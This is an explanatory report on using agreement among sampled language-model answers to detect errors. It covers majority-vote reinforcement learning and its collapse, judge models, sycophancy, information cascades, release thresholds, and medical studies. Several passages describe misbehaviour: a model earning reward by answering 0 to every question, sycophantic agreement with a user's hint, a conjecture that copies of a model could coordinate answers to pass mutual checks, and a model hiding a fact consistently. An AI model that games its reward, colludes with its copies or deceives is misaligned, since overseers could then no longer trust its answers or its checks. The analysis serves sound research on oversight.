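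The evidence for this link is thin. It comes from differences between at most ten models, and the link largely disappears within a single model, where concepts applied more consistently are no more likely to lead to mistakes (p = 0.66). The link is also considerably weaker without one of the twelve tests, in which a model gives an incomplete reason for a correct answer and then assesses it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would also score well on many of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. Still, their results give no reason to think that a model is a safer judge of its own answers because it applies its concepts consistently, since it can also apply a mistaken concept consistently.

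Choosing a judge from another company may help less than expected. In Kohli's test, the correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Using a panel of judges didn't reliably improve accuracy either. All nine together were right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On another dataset, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%, though finding the best model requires labeled pairs. Asking the judges to reason before they answered made their errors more alike, so the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent votes to 1.9.

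A different kind of judge could help more. A program that looks up drug names in a medical database would distinguish hydralazine from hydroxyzine even if the answering model confused them, but it couldn't compare two paragraphs of advice.

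## What happens when models are rewarded or pressed to agree?

Agreement is useful evidence when it comes only from what the models know about the question. If a developer trains a model to agree with itself, or a prompt steers every reply towards the same answer, the agreement score partly measures the effect of the training or the prompt. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

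### Training a model on its own majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For maths and science questions, the program usually scores each attempt by comparing it with a known correct answer. If nobody knows the answer, developers can instead use the one the model gives most often. Researchers often call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model can train on the same questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers.

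In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each question sixteen times and used the most common final answer as the label. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 if it didn't. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, give a formula for one such update. Suppose N_a of the G sampled answers are a, and a share f of all the samples match the majority. The raw score of answer a then changes in proportion to

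(N_a/G)(1 − f) if a is the majority answer, and −(N_a/G)f if it isn't

Take the ten replies about a drug dose again, six for 5 mg and four for 50 mg. The raw score of 5 mg rises by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and that of 50 mg falls by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the model's probabilities were 60% and 40% before the update, 5 mg now has 71%. (This uses a step size of 1 to make the change visible. A typical step in Hwang and colleagues' experiments was about 0.1.)

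| Correct dose | Label used for the reward | Chance of a correct answer before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | Majority answer | 60% | 71% |
| 50 mg | Majority answer | 40% | 29% |
| 50 mg | Correct answer | 40% | 52% |

The first two rows describe the same update. In both, the model becomes more consistent and its average reward goes up, so you can't tell from the reward which row applies.

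If all ten answers match, f is 1 and the update is zero, so the reward can't correct a mistake that all ten answers share.

### Why the leading answer heads for certainty

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is true. The most likely answer usually wins the vote and earns the reward, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. In the dosage example, five updates of the size above would raise the probability of 5 mg from 60% to about 89%, if the samples always matched the probabilities.

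Zhang and colleagues' training objective includes a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the original model. If the same answer always gets the reward, the objective is highest when that answer's odds are e^(1/λ) times their original value, so its probability stays slightly below 1. With λ at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the gap below 1 hardly matters.

The other, more important qualification is that the most likely answer can lose the vote in a small sample. If a model gives one dose 60% of the time and another 40%, the less likely dose wins about 17% of ten-sample votes outright and ties in another 20%. A few early wins can put the less likely answer in the lead, and the same feedback then strengthens that lead.

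### A model that answered 0 to everything

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with this reward. The model's results improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. In two replies they printed from step 846, the model worked out the correct answer but gave its final answer as 0. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 g of water, and the model correctly calculated that this required 68.4 g of sucrose. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance that grows with speed, and the model derived the correct formula, τ₀/k.

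Both replies earned the full reward because all the other samples also gave 0 as the final answer. A model can always agree with itself by giving the same answer to every question, without solving any of them. An agreement check on the final answers would have shown a largest share of 1 and an entropy of 0.

A user would soon notice a model that answers 0 to everything. A model that learned to give every patient the usual dose would earn its reward in the same way, but its answers would look much more plausible.

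### When a wrong majority becomes fixed

Hwang and colleagues studied how early in training one option becomes the clear leader. They trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with ten options, and considered a question settled once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions settled, and no other option overtook the leading one on any of them.

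The outcome depends on how close the two leading answers are at the start and how much luck there is in the early votes. In the simplest version of their theory, each answer has its own adjustable score, and

P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ(gap / noise)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the initial difference between the two raw scores, and the noise is the accumulated effect of random votes. A runner-up that starts level has a 50% chance, one that starts one unit of noise behind has 16%, and one that starts two units behind has 2%.

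In real networks, an update to one answer also changes the scores of others. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to forecast which answers would win. Their forecasts beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Questions that are trained together also affect one another. In sets of 64 questions, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without this influence.

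Training makes agreement less useful as evidence because it erases differences in how strongly the model originally favored its answers. One question may have started with a 52% to 48% split and another with 90% to 10%, but after training the winning answer to each has at least 95%. Ten new samples will look much the same for both questions, although the model was nearly undecided on the first before training.

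Hwang and colleagues tested only single-letter answers, without long reasoning. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked maths problems for which models wrote out their reasoning. Across three models, accuracy fell during training on 21.6% of the problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they had previously failed.

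This comparison is lopsided because a problem that a model could sometimes solve before training doesn't count as learned, even if the model solves it nearly every time afterward. The figures also vary widely between models. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama 3.2 3B but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them.

Llama's average accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because gains on other problems outweighed the losses, so the average alone would not have shown the damage. On the problems where Llama got worse, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at first, but almost none by the last third of training.

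Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. They call it the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It typically rises early and then drops as the answers settle, before accuracy visibly suffers. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% after the rate had collapsed. A falling flip rate looks like growing confidence, which it often is on easy problems.

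### Agreement grows faster than accuracy

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, using majority answers as labels in one run and correct answers in the other. The share of samples that matched the majority grew much faster with majority labels. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

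Training on majority labels raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, and training on correct labels raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% is an upper bound rather than a fair comparison, because that model trained on the answers to its own test. With majority labels, agreement was near its maximum even though more than three quarters of the answers were wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the same drift in a model that was doing well. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with majority labels and once with correct labels. The gap between the average reward and the true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 with majority labels, but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 with correct ones. A threshold chosen before training on majority labels, such as "trust answers with at least 80% agreement", will therefore let more errors through afterwards.

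### Why the training often works anyway

Despite all this, majority labels can work nearly as well as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on one collection of maths questions and tested them on others. These are the accuracies on MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | Majority labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
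| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

This is surprising if we consider each question separately, since a wrong majority teaches the model a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues explain it by looking at all the questions in a training step together. Each question contributes a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters, and training applies the sum. With 64 to 128 questions per step, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions.

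What matters, then, is whether the wrong labels push in a common direction. If B gradients have length 1 and an average cosine of ρ with one another, their sum has length

√(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

With 256 gradients and ρ = 0, the length is 16, because most of the changes cancel. With ρ = 0.022, it is 41. Wilson and colleagues measured ρ = 0.022 for correct labels on questions with a correct majority, so these labels tend to reinforce one another. For the errors that wrong majorities introduced, ρ was below 0.0005, so they mostly cancel out.

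They checked this by corrupting correct labels. Flipping about 20% of them at random did not change the direction of the combined update. When they instead flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct replies as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the cosine between the combined update and the correct one fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by this rule, the cosine was negative, so training would have moved the model away from the correct answers.

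Training on majority labels even corrected some wrong majorities. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, which the model didn't train on, 66 initially had a wrong majority. After 20 training steps, the majority was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on correct labels still worked better. The majority of 64 samples was then right on 84.5% of all MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.2% after training on majority labels.

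Wilson and colleagues expect the cancellation to fail if many questions involve the same misconception, or if the model revisits the same questions until its errors accumulate. These conditions would explain much of the conflict with the failures above. Yang and colleagues trained repeatedly on 30 problems. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 questions, 64 per step, so by step 846 their model had probably seen each question about fifty times. The answer 0 is also an extreme case of a shared error, since it pushes the model in a similar direction on every question.

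This explanation is based on fairly short training runs of one model, although the gradient measurements cover five models. Over nine steps, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

The effect also depends on the starting model. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, majority labels helped only models with extra training in mathematics. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at first, but improved when they trained it on written-out reasoning before using majority labels. They link success to whether a model's reasoning supports its final answer, and found that the variety of its answers didn't predict success.

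### Attempts to repair the reward

In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) try to recover correct answers that lose the vote. Their method links samples with the same final answer, and makes the links stronger if the reasoning is similar and the model assigned high probability to what it wrote. A small, tightly linked group can then beat a larger, looser one.

They derive that if n samples are right and m share a wrong answer, the links in the correct group must be more than (m − 1)/(n − 1) times as strong as those in the wrong group. For 8 right and 24 wrong samples, that is 23/7, or about 3.3 times. The required ratio is lower if the model is more confident in the correct samples, and it falls below 1 with the confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon observed.

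Across 42 combinations of model and test, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 20.4 for majority labels. The 1.3-point advantage is an average, and CoRE did worse than majority labels in some combinations. On graduate-level science questions, for example, Qwen3-8B reached 37.4% with CoRE and 42.0% with majority labels. CoRE can help only if some samples are right, the right ones support one another, and the model isn't more confident in the wrong ones.

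Other fixes make models converge on an answer more slowly. Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skip questions that were once contested but now have a firm majority. With these changes, Llama's accuracy fell on 28.0% of problems, down from 60.2%. Average accuracy was two to five points higher than with ordinary majority labels, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions whose samples contain few different answers. Their full method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to 23.5%, a gain of less than half a problem out of 30.

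Neither repair can tell a correct consensus from a wrong one, so both also hold back some correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues instead reward a reply if the steps in its working point to its own final answer more than to the answers in other samples. This should penalise a reply that calculates 68.4 g and then answers 0, as long as another sample still answers 68.4 g. Once every sample answers 0, there is no other answer to compare it with, so a defence of this kind has to act before then.

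### When the sameness judge sets the reward

In these experiments, a program could compare the final answers because most were numbers, formulas or letters. Free-text answers need a judge to decide whether they mean the same thing, and the judge's mistakes then become part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe one existing method, EMPO, that groups answers by meaning and rewards them according to their group.

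If the judge groups 5 mg and 50 mg together, all ten answers earn the same reward and the update is zero. The model keeps giving both doses while receiving the reward for perfect agreement. Vague answers could be a bigger problem. Under a lenient rule, "start with a low dose" may match replies that name different doses, so it would earn a reward more reliably than any specific dose. Training would then make the model vaguer but no more accurate. This is a prediction based on how the reward works, and testing it would require checking the judge's groups by hand before and after training.

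Outside training, too, people can write text that misleads a judging model.

### Agents that see each other's answers

Agreement can also lose its value as evidence without any change to the models. Kohli's nine judges and the AI reviewers that Wei and colleagues tested shared errors even though they worked separately. Models that read one another's answers before replying can also copy mistakes they wouldn't have made alone.

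Economists call one version of this an information cascade. Suppose twenty agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. Their own judgements are independent, and each is right 70% of the time. If the first two say yes, the third has good reason to say yes even if its own judgement is no, because two judgements outweigh one. The others then can't infer its judgement from its answer, so the fourth agent and all the later ones are in the same position as the third.

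The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. When all twenty agree because of a cascade, they are therefore wrong in 9/58 of cases, or about 16%. If the twenty had answered separately, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Adding more agents to the queue doesn't help, because everyone after the second only repeats the first two.

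The agents in this example behave sensibly, so the problem is hard to avoid by choosing better models. Real models may defer more or less, depending on the model, the prompt and whether they see reasons or only answers. An agent can also be right to change its answer after reading another's. If one agent points out an arithmetic mistake and the others correct it, their agreement is better founded than before.

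A system can keep both benefits by recording each agent's answer before it sees any others. The agreement score should come from these first answers, even if the final answer comes from a discussion. A tester can find out whether agents respond to arguments or to the vote count by showing some agents only the reasons and others only the count.

### A user who hints at the answer

Chatbots sometimes tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. When a user asks "It's 50 mg, isn't it?", the prompt for every sample contains the same hint. Suppose the model would say 50 mg 40% of the time without the hint, and the hint multiplies the odds of that answer by 50. The probability of that answer rises to 97%, and if the model is sampled ten times, there is about a 74% chance that all ten answers will be 50 mg.

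The samples are still independent draws, and even a perfect sameness judge would score them as in full agreement. But the score now measures how the model responds to the hint. The user may well take ten repetitions of their own guess as confirmation.

Unlike the effects of training, the effect of a hint disappears when the hint is removed. The user can ask again in a new conversation without suggesting an answer, or collect some samples by asking "Is it 5 mg?" and others by asking "Is it 50 mg?" An answer that stays the same under both hints is much better evidence than ten matching replies to one of them. In a long conversation, the hint may be many messages back, so a neutral final question isn't enough.

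### One faulty source

Models that read the same document can agree because they all copied it correctly. Suppose a drug leaflet gives the wrong dose 5% of the time, and each of several models copies the stated dose correctly 98% of the time. When three models all report the leaflet's dose, they are wrong 5% of the time, and the same is true of thirty models. Extra models catch copying mistakes but not mistakes in the leaflet. Similarly, the four systems that searched annual reports for debt covenants failed together because they used the same software rules.

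A second source helps if it is independent. If two leaflets were each wrong 5% of the time, with unrelated errors, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Two websites that copied the dose from the same leaflet count as one source, however many models read them. A tester can check how much the answers depend on a document by changing the dose in a copy and asking the models again. If every model reports the altered dose, their agreement is evidence of what the document says, and someone still has to check whether the document is right.

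### Could a model coordinate its answers on purpose?

A capable model might work out that its answers will be compared with those of other copies, and give the answer it expects them to give instead of the one it thinks is most likely true. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, because they have the same parameters and each could predict the others fairly well, much as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. This would matter most where copies of one model check each other's work, because they could approve the same bad answer.

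This is a conjecture, and the training failures above aren't evidence for it. Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 because the reward had made that answer more likely over hundreds of updates. The model didn't have to predict its other samples or represent that they were being compared. Cascades, hints and faulty sources also produce agreement without such a plan.

An experiment could test for coordination by asking a model the same questions with and without a note that its answers will be compared with those of other copies. The conjecture would have some support if the note increased agreement but not accuracy, and if the model, when asked privately, rejected the answers on which agreement had increased. Researchers would still have to rule out the simpler explanation that the model took the note as an instruction to give the most conventional answer.

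## How well does agreement work for deciding which answers to release, withhold or send to a person?

An agreement score ranks answers from least to most doubtful, but someone who runs a chatbot still has to decide whether it should show each answer to the user, reply that it doesn't know, or pass the question to a person. Most systems release an answer if its warning score is at or below a threshold and hold it back otherwise.

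Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer. A stricter threshold lowers coverage but should also lower the error rate among the released answers. Neither figure means much alone, since a system could avoid all errors by releasing nothing.

### A thousand answers

Take 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Of the wrong ones, 80 are consistent errors and the other 120 are scattered. The system releases an answer only if the sameness judge puts all its samples in one group. Suppose 90% of the right answers pass, along with all the consistent errors. The rest depends on how often the judge wrongly merges the varied samples behind a scattered error:

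| Scattered errors that the judge merges | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 80 | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 720 | 86 | 80.6% | 10.7% |
| 30% | 720 | 116 | 83.6% | 13.9% |

Without the check, the error rate would be 20%. A judge that merges 5% of the scattered errors gets nearly all of the possible improvement, but even with a perfect judge, one in ten released answers is wrong. The threshold can't be stricter because the samples already have to be unanimous. To reach a 5% error rate, the system would have to release 1,520 right answers alongside the 80 consistent errors, and only 800 right answers exist.

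False splits mainly reduce coverage. If a judge never merges answers wrongly, but its false splits cut the number of right answers released from 720 to 480 and cut consistent errors in the same proportion, it also releases about 53 wrong answers. The error rate is still 10%, but only 53% of questions get an answer.

The withheld answers can go to a person. In the 5% row, 114 of the 194 withheld answers are wrong, while a reviewer who checked 194 answers at random would find only about 39 errors. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, recommend such targeted review for systems that produce too many answers for people to check them all. However, the reviewer does not see the 86 wrong answers that passed.

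Releasing an answer makes sense only if its chance of being wrong is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs fifty times as much as a review, the limit is 2%. The unanimous answers in this example are wrong at least 10% of the time, so at that limit all 1,000 should go to a person, and the agreement check saves no work.

### Why a good AUROC doesn't settle the error rate

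The AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, but the error rate among released answers does. In the 5% row, the system releases 90% of the right answers and 43% of the wrong ones. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same percentages would give an error rate of 32% instead of 10.7%.

Where the errors fall in the ranking also matters. Two scores could both have an AUROC of 0.9 on 800 right and 200 wrong answers. One ranks every wrong answer as more doubtful than 720 of the right ones, so the system can release those 720 without error. The other ranks 180 of the wrong answers as more doubtful than every right one, but the remaining 20 as the safest of all. If the system releases only the 100 safest answers, 20 of them are wrong. Consistent errors cause a milder form of this problem, because they tie with the safest right answers.

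Bouchard and Chauhan tested a rescaled version of semantic entropy on Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to 1,000 arithmetic word problems, and it had an AUROC of 0.88. The threshold with the best F1 score released 91% of the right answers, but 14% of the released answers were wrong. On questions from Google searches, which the model found much harder, the same procedure gave an error rate of 49%, which a stricter threshold reduced to 37%. Gemini 1.0 is long out of date, but the F1 score is still a poor way to choose a threshold if there is a limit on errors, because it rewards a system for releasing many right answers as well as for avoiding wrong ones.

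AUROC can also be a poor guide for choosing between models. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven clinical specialties. It sampled ten replies to each question, shuffling the options every time, and grouped the replies by the chosen option, so it hardly needed a judge to decide whether they agreed. Semantic entropy was the best uncertainty score overall. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC but was one of the least accurate. It got only about half the questions right in the six most common specialties, while DeepSeek-R1 70B got 83% to 89% right.

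Llama 3.2 3B was also among the worst for calibration, which measures whether answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. The results varied between specialties, so a threshold that works for cardiology may not work for paediatrics.

### Setting the threshold on questions with known answers

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* describes a more direct way to choose. The operator first picks a target error rate, such as 10%. Then they take a set of questions with known answers and find the loosest threshold at which no more than 10% of the released answers are wrong. The paper tests how well this works by applying the threshold to new questions, and averages the gap between the actual error rate and the target:

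average of |actual error rate − target|, over targets from 5% to 30%

With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores brought the error rate down to 15% only when the system answered almost nothing. When the target error rate was strict, the actual rate stayed well above it. A plot for Qwen3 4B on trivia questions suggests why, since many of the model's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of exactly zero.

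As a remedy, the paper adds a classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether the answer will be right. The classifier gave different scores to answers tied at zero entropy. Combining it with the entropy scores usually lowered the error rate at a given coverage and brought the error rate closer to the target. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on the hardest set of medical questions, where the combination didn't reliably bring the error rate closer to the target. The classifier needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals. All four models in the test were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

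Even without consistent errors, the error rate of a threshold chosen using a few hundred answers is uncertain. If 10 of 200 released answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target also makes the error rate look slightly lower than it is, because a threshold can meet the target partly by luck.

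### An audit of a model on people's own devices

Some language models run on a phone or laptop, and nobody checks their answers before the user sees them. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audited Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and which developers can build into their apps. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance. About 68% of its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80.

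The researchers tested whether a user could tell these errors from right answers. They trained a classifier on 15 visible features of 3,019 confident short answers, 2,161 of them wrong. The features included length, readability and hedging. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.55, and the researchers conclude that the errors carry no useful visible sign. However, the test involved no people, and none of the features measured whether an answer was plausible. A user who knows something about the subject would probably do better, though people often ask about subjects they don't know.

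Pandey and colleagues then compared several warning signals. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | Replies needed | Trivia | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Balance of hedging and checking in the written reasoning | 1 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Both of these combined | 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five replies | 5 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

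Agreement was the best signal on both tasks, but it beat the best low-computation signal by 0.19 on trivia and only 0.11 on maths. Reply length is a fairly good signal in maths, perhaps because the model writes more when a problem is hard, and measuring it takes almost no computation. Generating five replies takes five times as much computation as generating one, which drains a phone's battery.

When the researchers used agreement to decide which answers to release, accuracy on trivia rose from 43% to 83%. They also report that confident errors fell from 57.3% to 4.9%, but the 4.9% is a share of all 103 questions, including those the system didn't answer. The system answered only 29 questions (28%) and got 5 of them wrong, so the error rate among released answers was 17%. With so few answers, the true rate could be from about 8% to 35%. The system released only 24 correct answers, while the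 model had originally answered 44 questions correctly.

The check did better on 76 questions with a false premise, such as ones about things that don't exist. Confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 2.6%. But the right response to every question was to decline or to challenge the premise, so a system that never answered would have had a perfect score.

### Specialist exams in women's health

In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 1,670 questions from the exams that UK doctors take to specialise in obstetrics and gynaecology. The questions came from a private collection, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o answered each question ten times in free text, and a language model grouped answers together if each entailed the other.

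Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's wording is under the model's own probabilities. Three specialists also graded the answers to 105 of the questions, and with their grades the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97. Yet they judged the grouping fully correct, with one meaning per group and no meaning shared between groups, for only 30% of these questions.

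Agreement can still rank answers correctly by how doubtful they are when the judge groups them badly. For example, if the judge splits ten matching answers into two groups and ten different guesses into eight, both counts are wrong, but the guesses still look more doubtful. The researchers also think the language model graded poorly, which would make the 0.76 figure too low.

The 0.97 may instead reflect how the answers were graded. *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), the study's preprint, reports that the specialists saw the groups while they were grading. They judged the largest group to be right for 90% of the questions with one group, 11% of those with two groups, and at most 5% of those with more. They were much more lenient when they graded a single answer, the one with the lowest perplexity, which they accepted for 37% of the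 questions with two groups. The specialists may therefore have rejected some groups because the judge had put them together badly. If so, the grouping influenced the grades it was supposed to predict, and 0.97 is too high. The 0.76 comes from sixteen times as many questions and is probably the better guide.

The percentages in the preprint imply that 21 of the 105 questions had a single group of answers, and that the specialists found two of those 21 answers wrong. A hospital that released only these unanimous answers would have covered 20% of the questions with an error rate of about 10%, though with so few answers the true error rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 29%.

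### The same cut-off for two radiology models

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) reported coverage and accuracy instead of an AUROC in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 questions about medical images, with fifteen samples per question. Each model judged which of its own answers meant the same thing. A medical student checked which answers were right and referred unclear cases to two radiologists.

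| Model | Entropy cut-off | Questions answered | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 (71%) | 51.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 (47%) | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 (89%) | 54.8% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 (71%) | 54.8% | 63.8% |

At the stricter cut-off, 24% of GPT-4o's released answers and 36% of GPT-4.1's were wrong. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate before filtering, but its answers varied less, so more of its errors passed the cut-off. Wienholt and colleagues therefore advise setting the cut-off separately for each model.

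The stricter cut-off of 0.3 is also more lenient than it looks, because these entropies use base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms it would be 0.69, about the entropy of an even split between two answers. If nine of the fifteen samples report one finding and six report another, the entropy is 0.29, so the system releases an answer.

Much of the improvement came from removing questions about abnormalities. Of the 706 questions, 500 came from a public test with equal numbers of questions about the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. Both models got roughly 70% to 83% right in the first three categories but only 13% or 14% on abnormalities, and the filter removed mostly abnormality questions. If the filter had changed only the mix of questions, and not the accuracy within each category, GPT-4o's accuracy on this test would have risen from 59% to 73%. It rose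 to 79%. For GPT-4.1, the change in the mix alone would have raised accuracy from 63% to 74%, and it rose to 76%.

A much simpler rule would have worked better than the filter for GPT-4.1. Refusing every question about abnormalities would have released 375 answers with 80% accuracy, while the filter released 373 with 76%. The filter released 31 answers about abnormalities, which are what a doctor most needs to know about, and 28 of them were wrong.

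Comparing fifteen answers in both directions takes the judge 210 checks. The researchers estimate that these checks account for about $0.61 of the $0.72 cost of each question. They recommend that in safety-critical work a radiologist verify any released answer before anyone acts on it.

### Questions that mislead a model every time

An agreement threshold set on ordinary exam questions can fail when the questions change. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions that suggest a familiar answer but include a detail that rules it out. In one, a patient with no brain takes a blood thinner, which normally raises concern about a brain bleed. GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible.

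The researchers ran each question fifteen times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs so that the replies could vary. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, while five doctors averaged 66%. For all the leading models, the answers agreed more than their accuracy justified, and the gap was much larger than on a standard set of clinical questions. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may avoid many of these traps.

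Newer chatbots give quite consistent medical advice. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three of them answered each of 150 questions about breathing problems twice. The two replies were clinically consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with Grok 4.1. They contradicted each other outright on one, three and five questions, respectively. An agreement check would rarely withhold any of these replies, so its value would depend on how many of the consistent replies were wrong.

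### Harmful replies and deception

The clinical studies often describe agreement as a safety measure, but their main tests measured whether answers were correct. A reply can also be dangerous because it is correct, for example if it gives working instructions for making a poison. Agreement is misleading in such cases. A model that refuses a dangerous request nine times out of ten and complies once has an entropy of 0.33, while one that complies all ten times has an entropy of 0, so the score ranks the worse model as more trustworthy.

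Repeated sampling is still useful for finding rare failures. A model that complies with a harmful request 2% of the time will usually pass a single test. Ten samples have an 18% chance of catching it, and a hundred have an 87% chance. But the judge then has to decide whether any reply is harmful, not whether the replies match.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) found a related signal within single replies. Four models responded to 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their average entropy per token, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 0.37 to 0.68 lower when they refused than when they produced harmful text. Refusals often use stock phrases, which may explain part of the difference. This entropy measures uncertainty about wording, so the result doesn't show that several harmful replies would disagree with one another.

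Deception raises a similar problem. A model told to hide a fact may do so in every reply, and its false answers will then look just like a consistent error. Asking about separate details in new conversations might expose a cover story that the model has to make up as it goes, but it wouldn't expose a simple denial, which is easy to repeat.

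## How can a model that judges sameness be tested before it is relied on?

Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot to answer a question about medicines only when ten sampled answers agree. It first needs to know how often the model that judges sameness would group answers that lead to different treatment. To find out, the hospital has to test that model, with the prompt it will use, on answers from its own chatbot. A published accuracy figure isn't enough, because entailment models that grouped short answers with 94% accuracy in one audit often failed to match short answers with long ones in another test.

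### Writing down which differences matter

People who know the field should first list the differences between answers that would change a decision. For medicines, these might include differences in the drug, the dose, the unit, how often to take it, the use of "not", and conditions such as the patient having healthy kidneys. They should also list differences that don't matter, such as an extra sentence on how the drug works.

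Without such a list, testers can't tell a mistake by the judge from a disagreement about definitions. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a model that compared bibliography entries with the correct ones, field by field. A person relabelled 521 of the fields and agreed with the model on 419 (80%). Some disagreements were about the type of publication. The person counted related types as a partial match, as the guidelines required, while the model was stricter.

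The experts should finish the list before they see any of the judge's verdicts. Otherwise they may be tempted to dismiss the differences the judge missed as unimportant.

### Choosing the pairs

Most test pairs should come from real samples, since these have the uneven lengths and odd wording found in actual use. The tester should include pairs that the judge accepted and pairs that it rejected. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that people agreed with an automatic check on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs of reworded questions. But the check had accepted all of these pairs, so the figure doesn't show how often it rejected good rewordings.

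The mix of acceptances and rejections in the test sample also affects the judge's measured accuracy. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), people reviewed 30 verdicts by a GPT-5 judge, half of them acceptances and half rejections. They disagreed with 2 of the 15 acceptances and 7 of the 15 rejections, so the judge was right in 70% of the sample. If it accepted 90% of pairs in normal use, the same error rates for acceptances and rejections would make it right 83% of the time.

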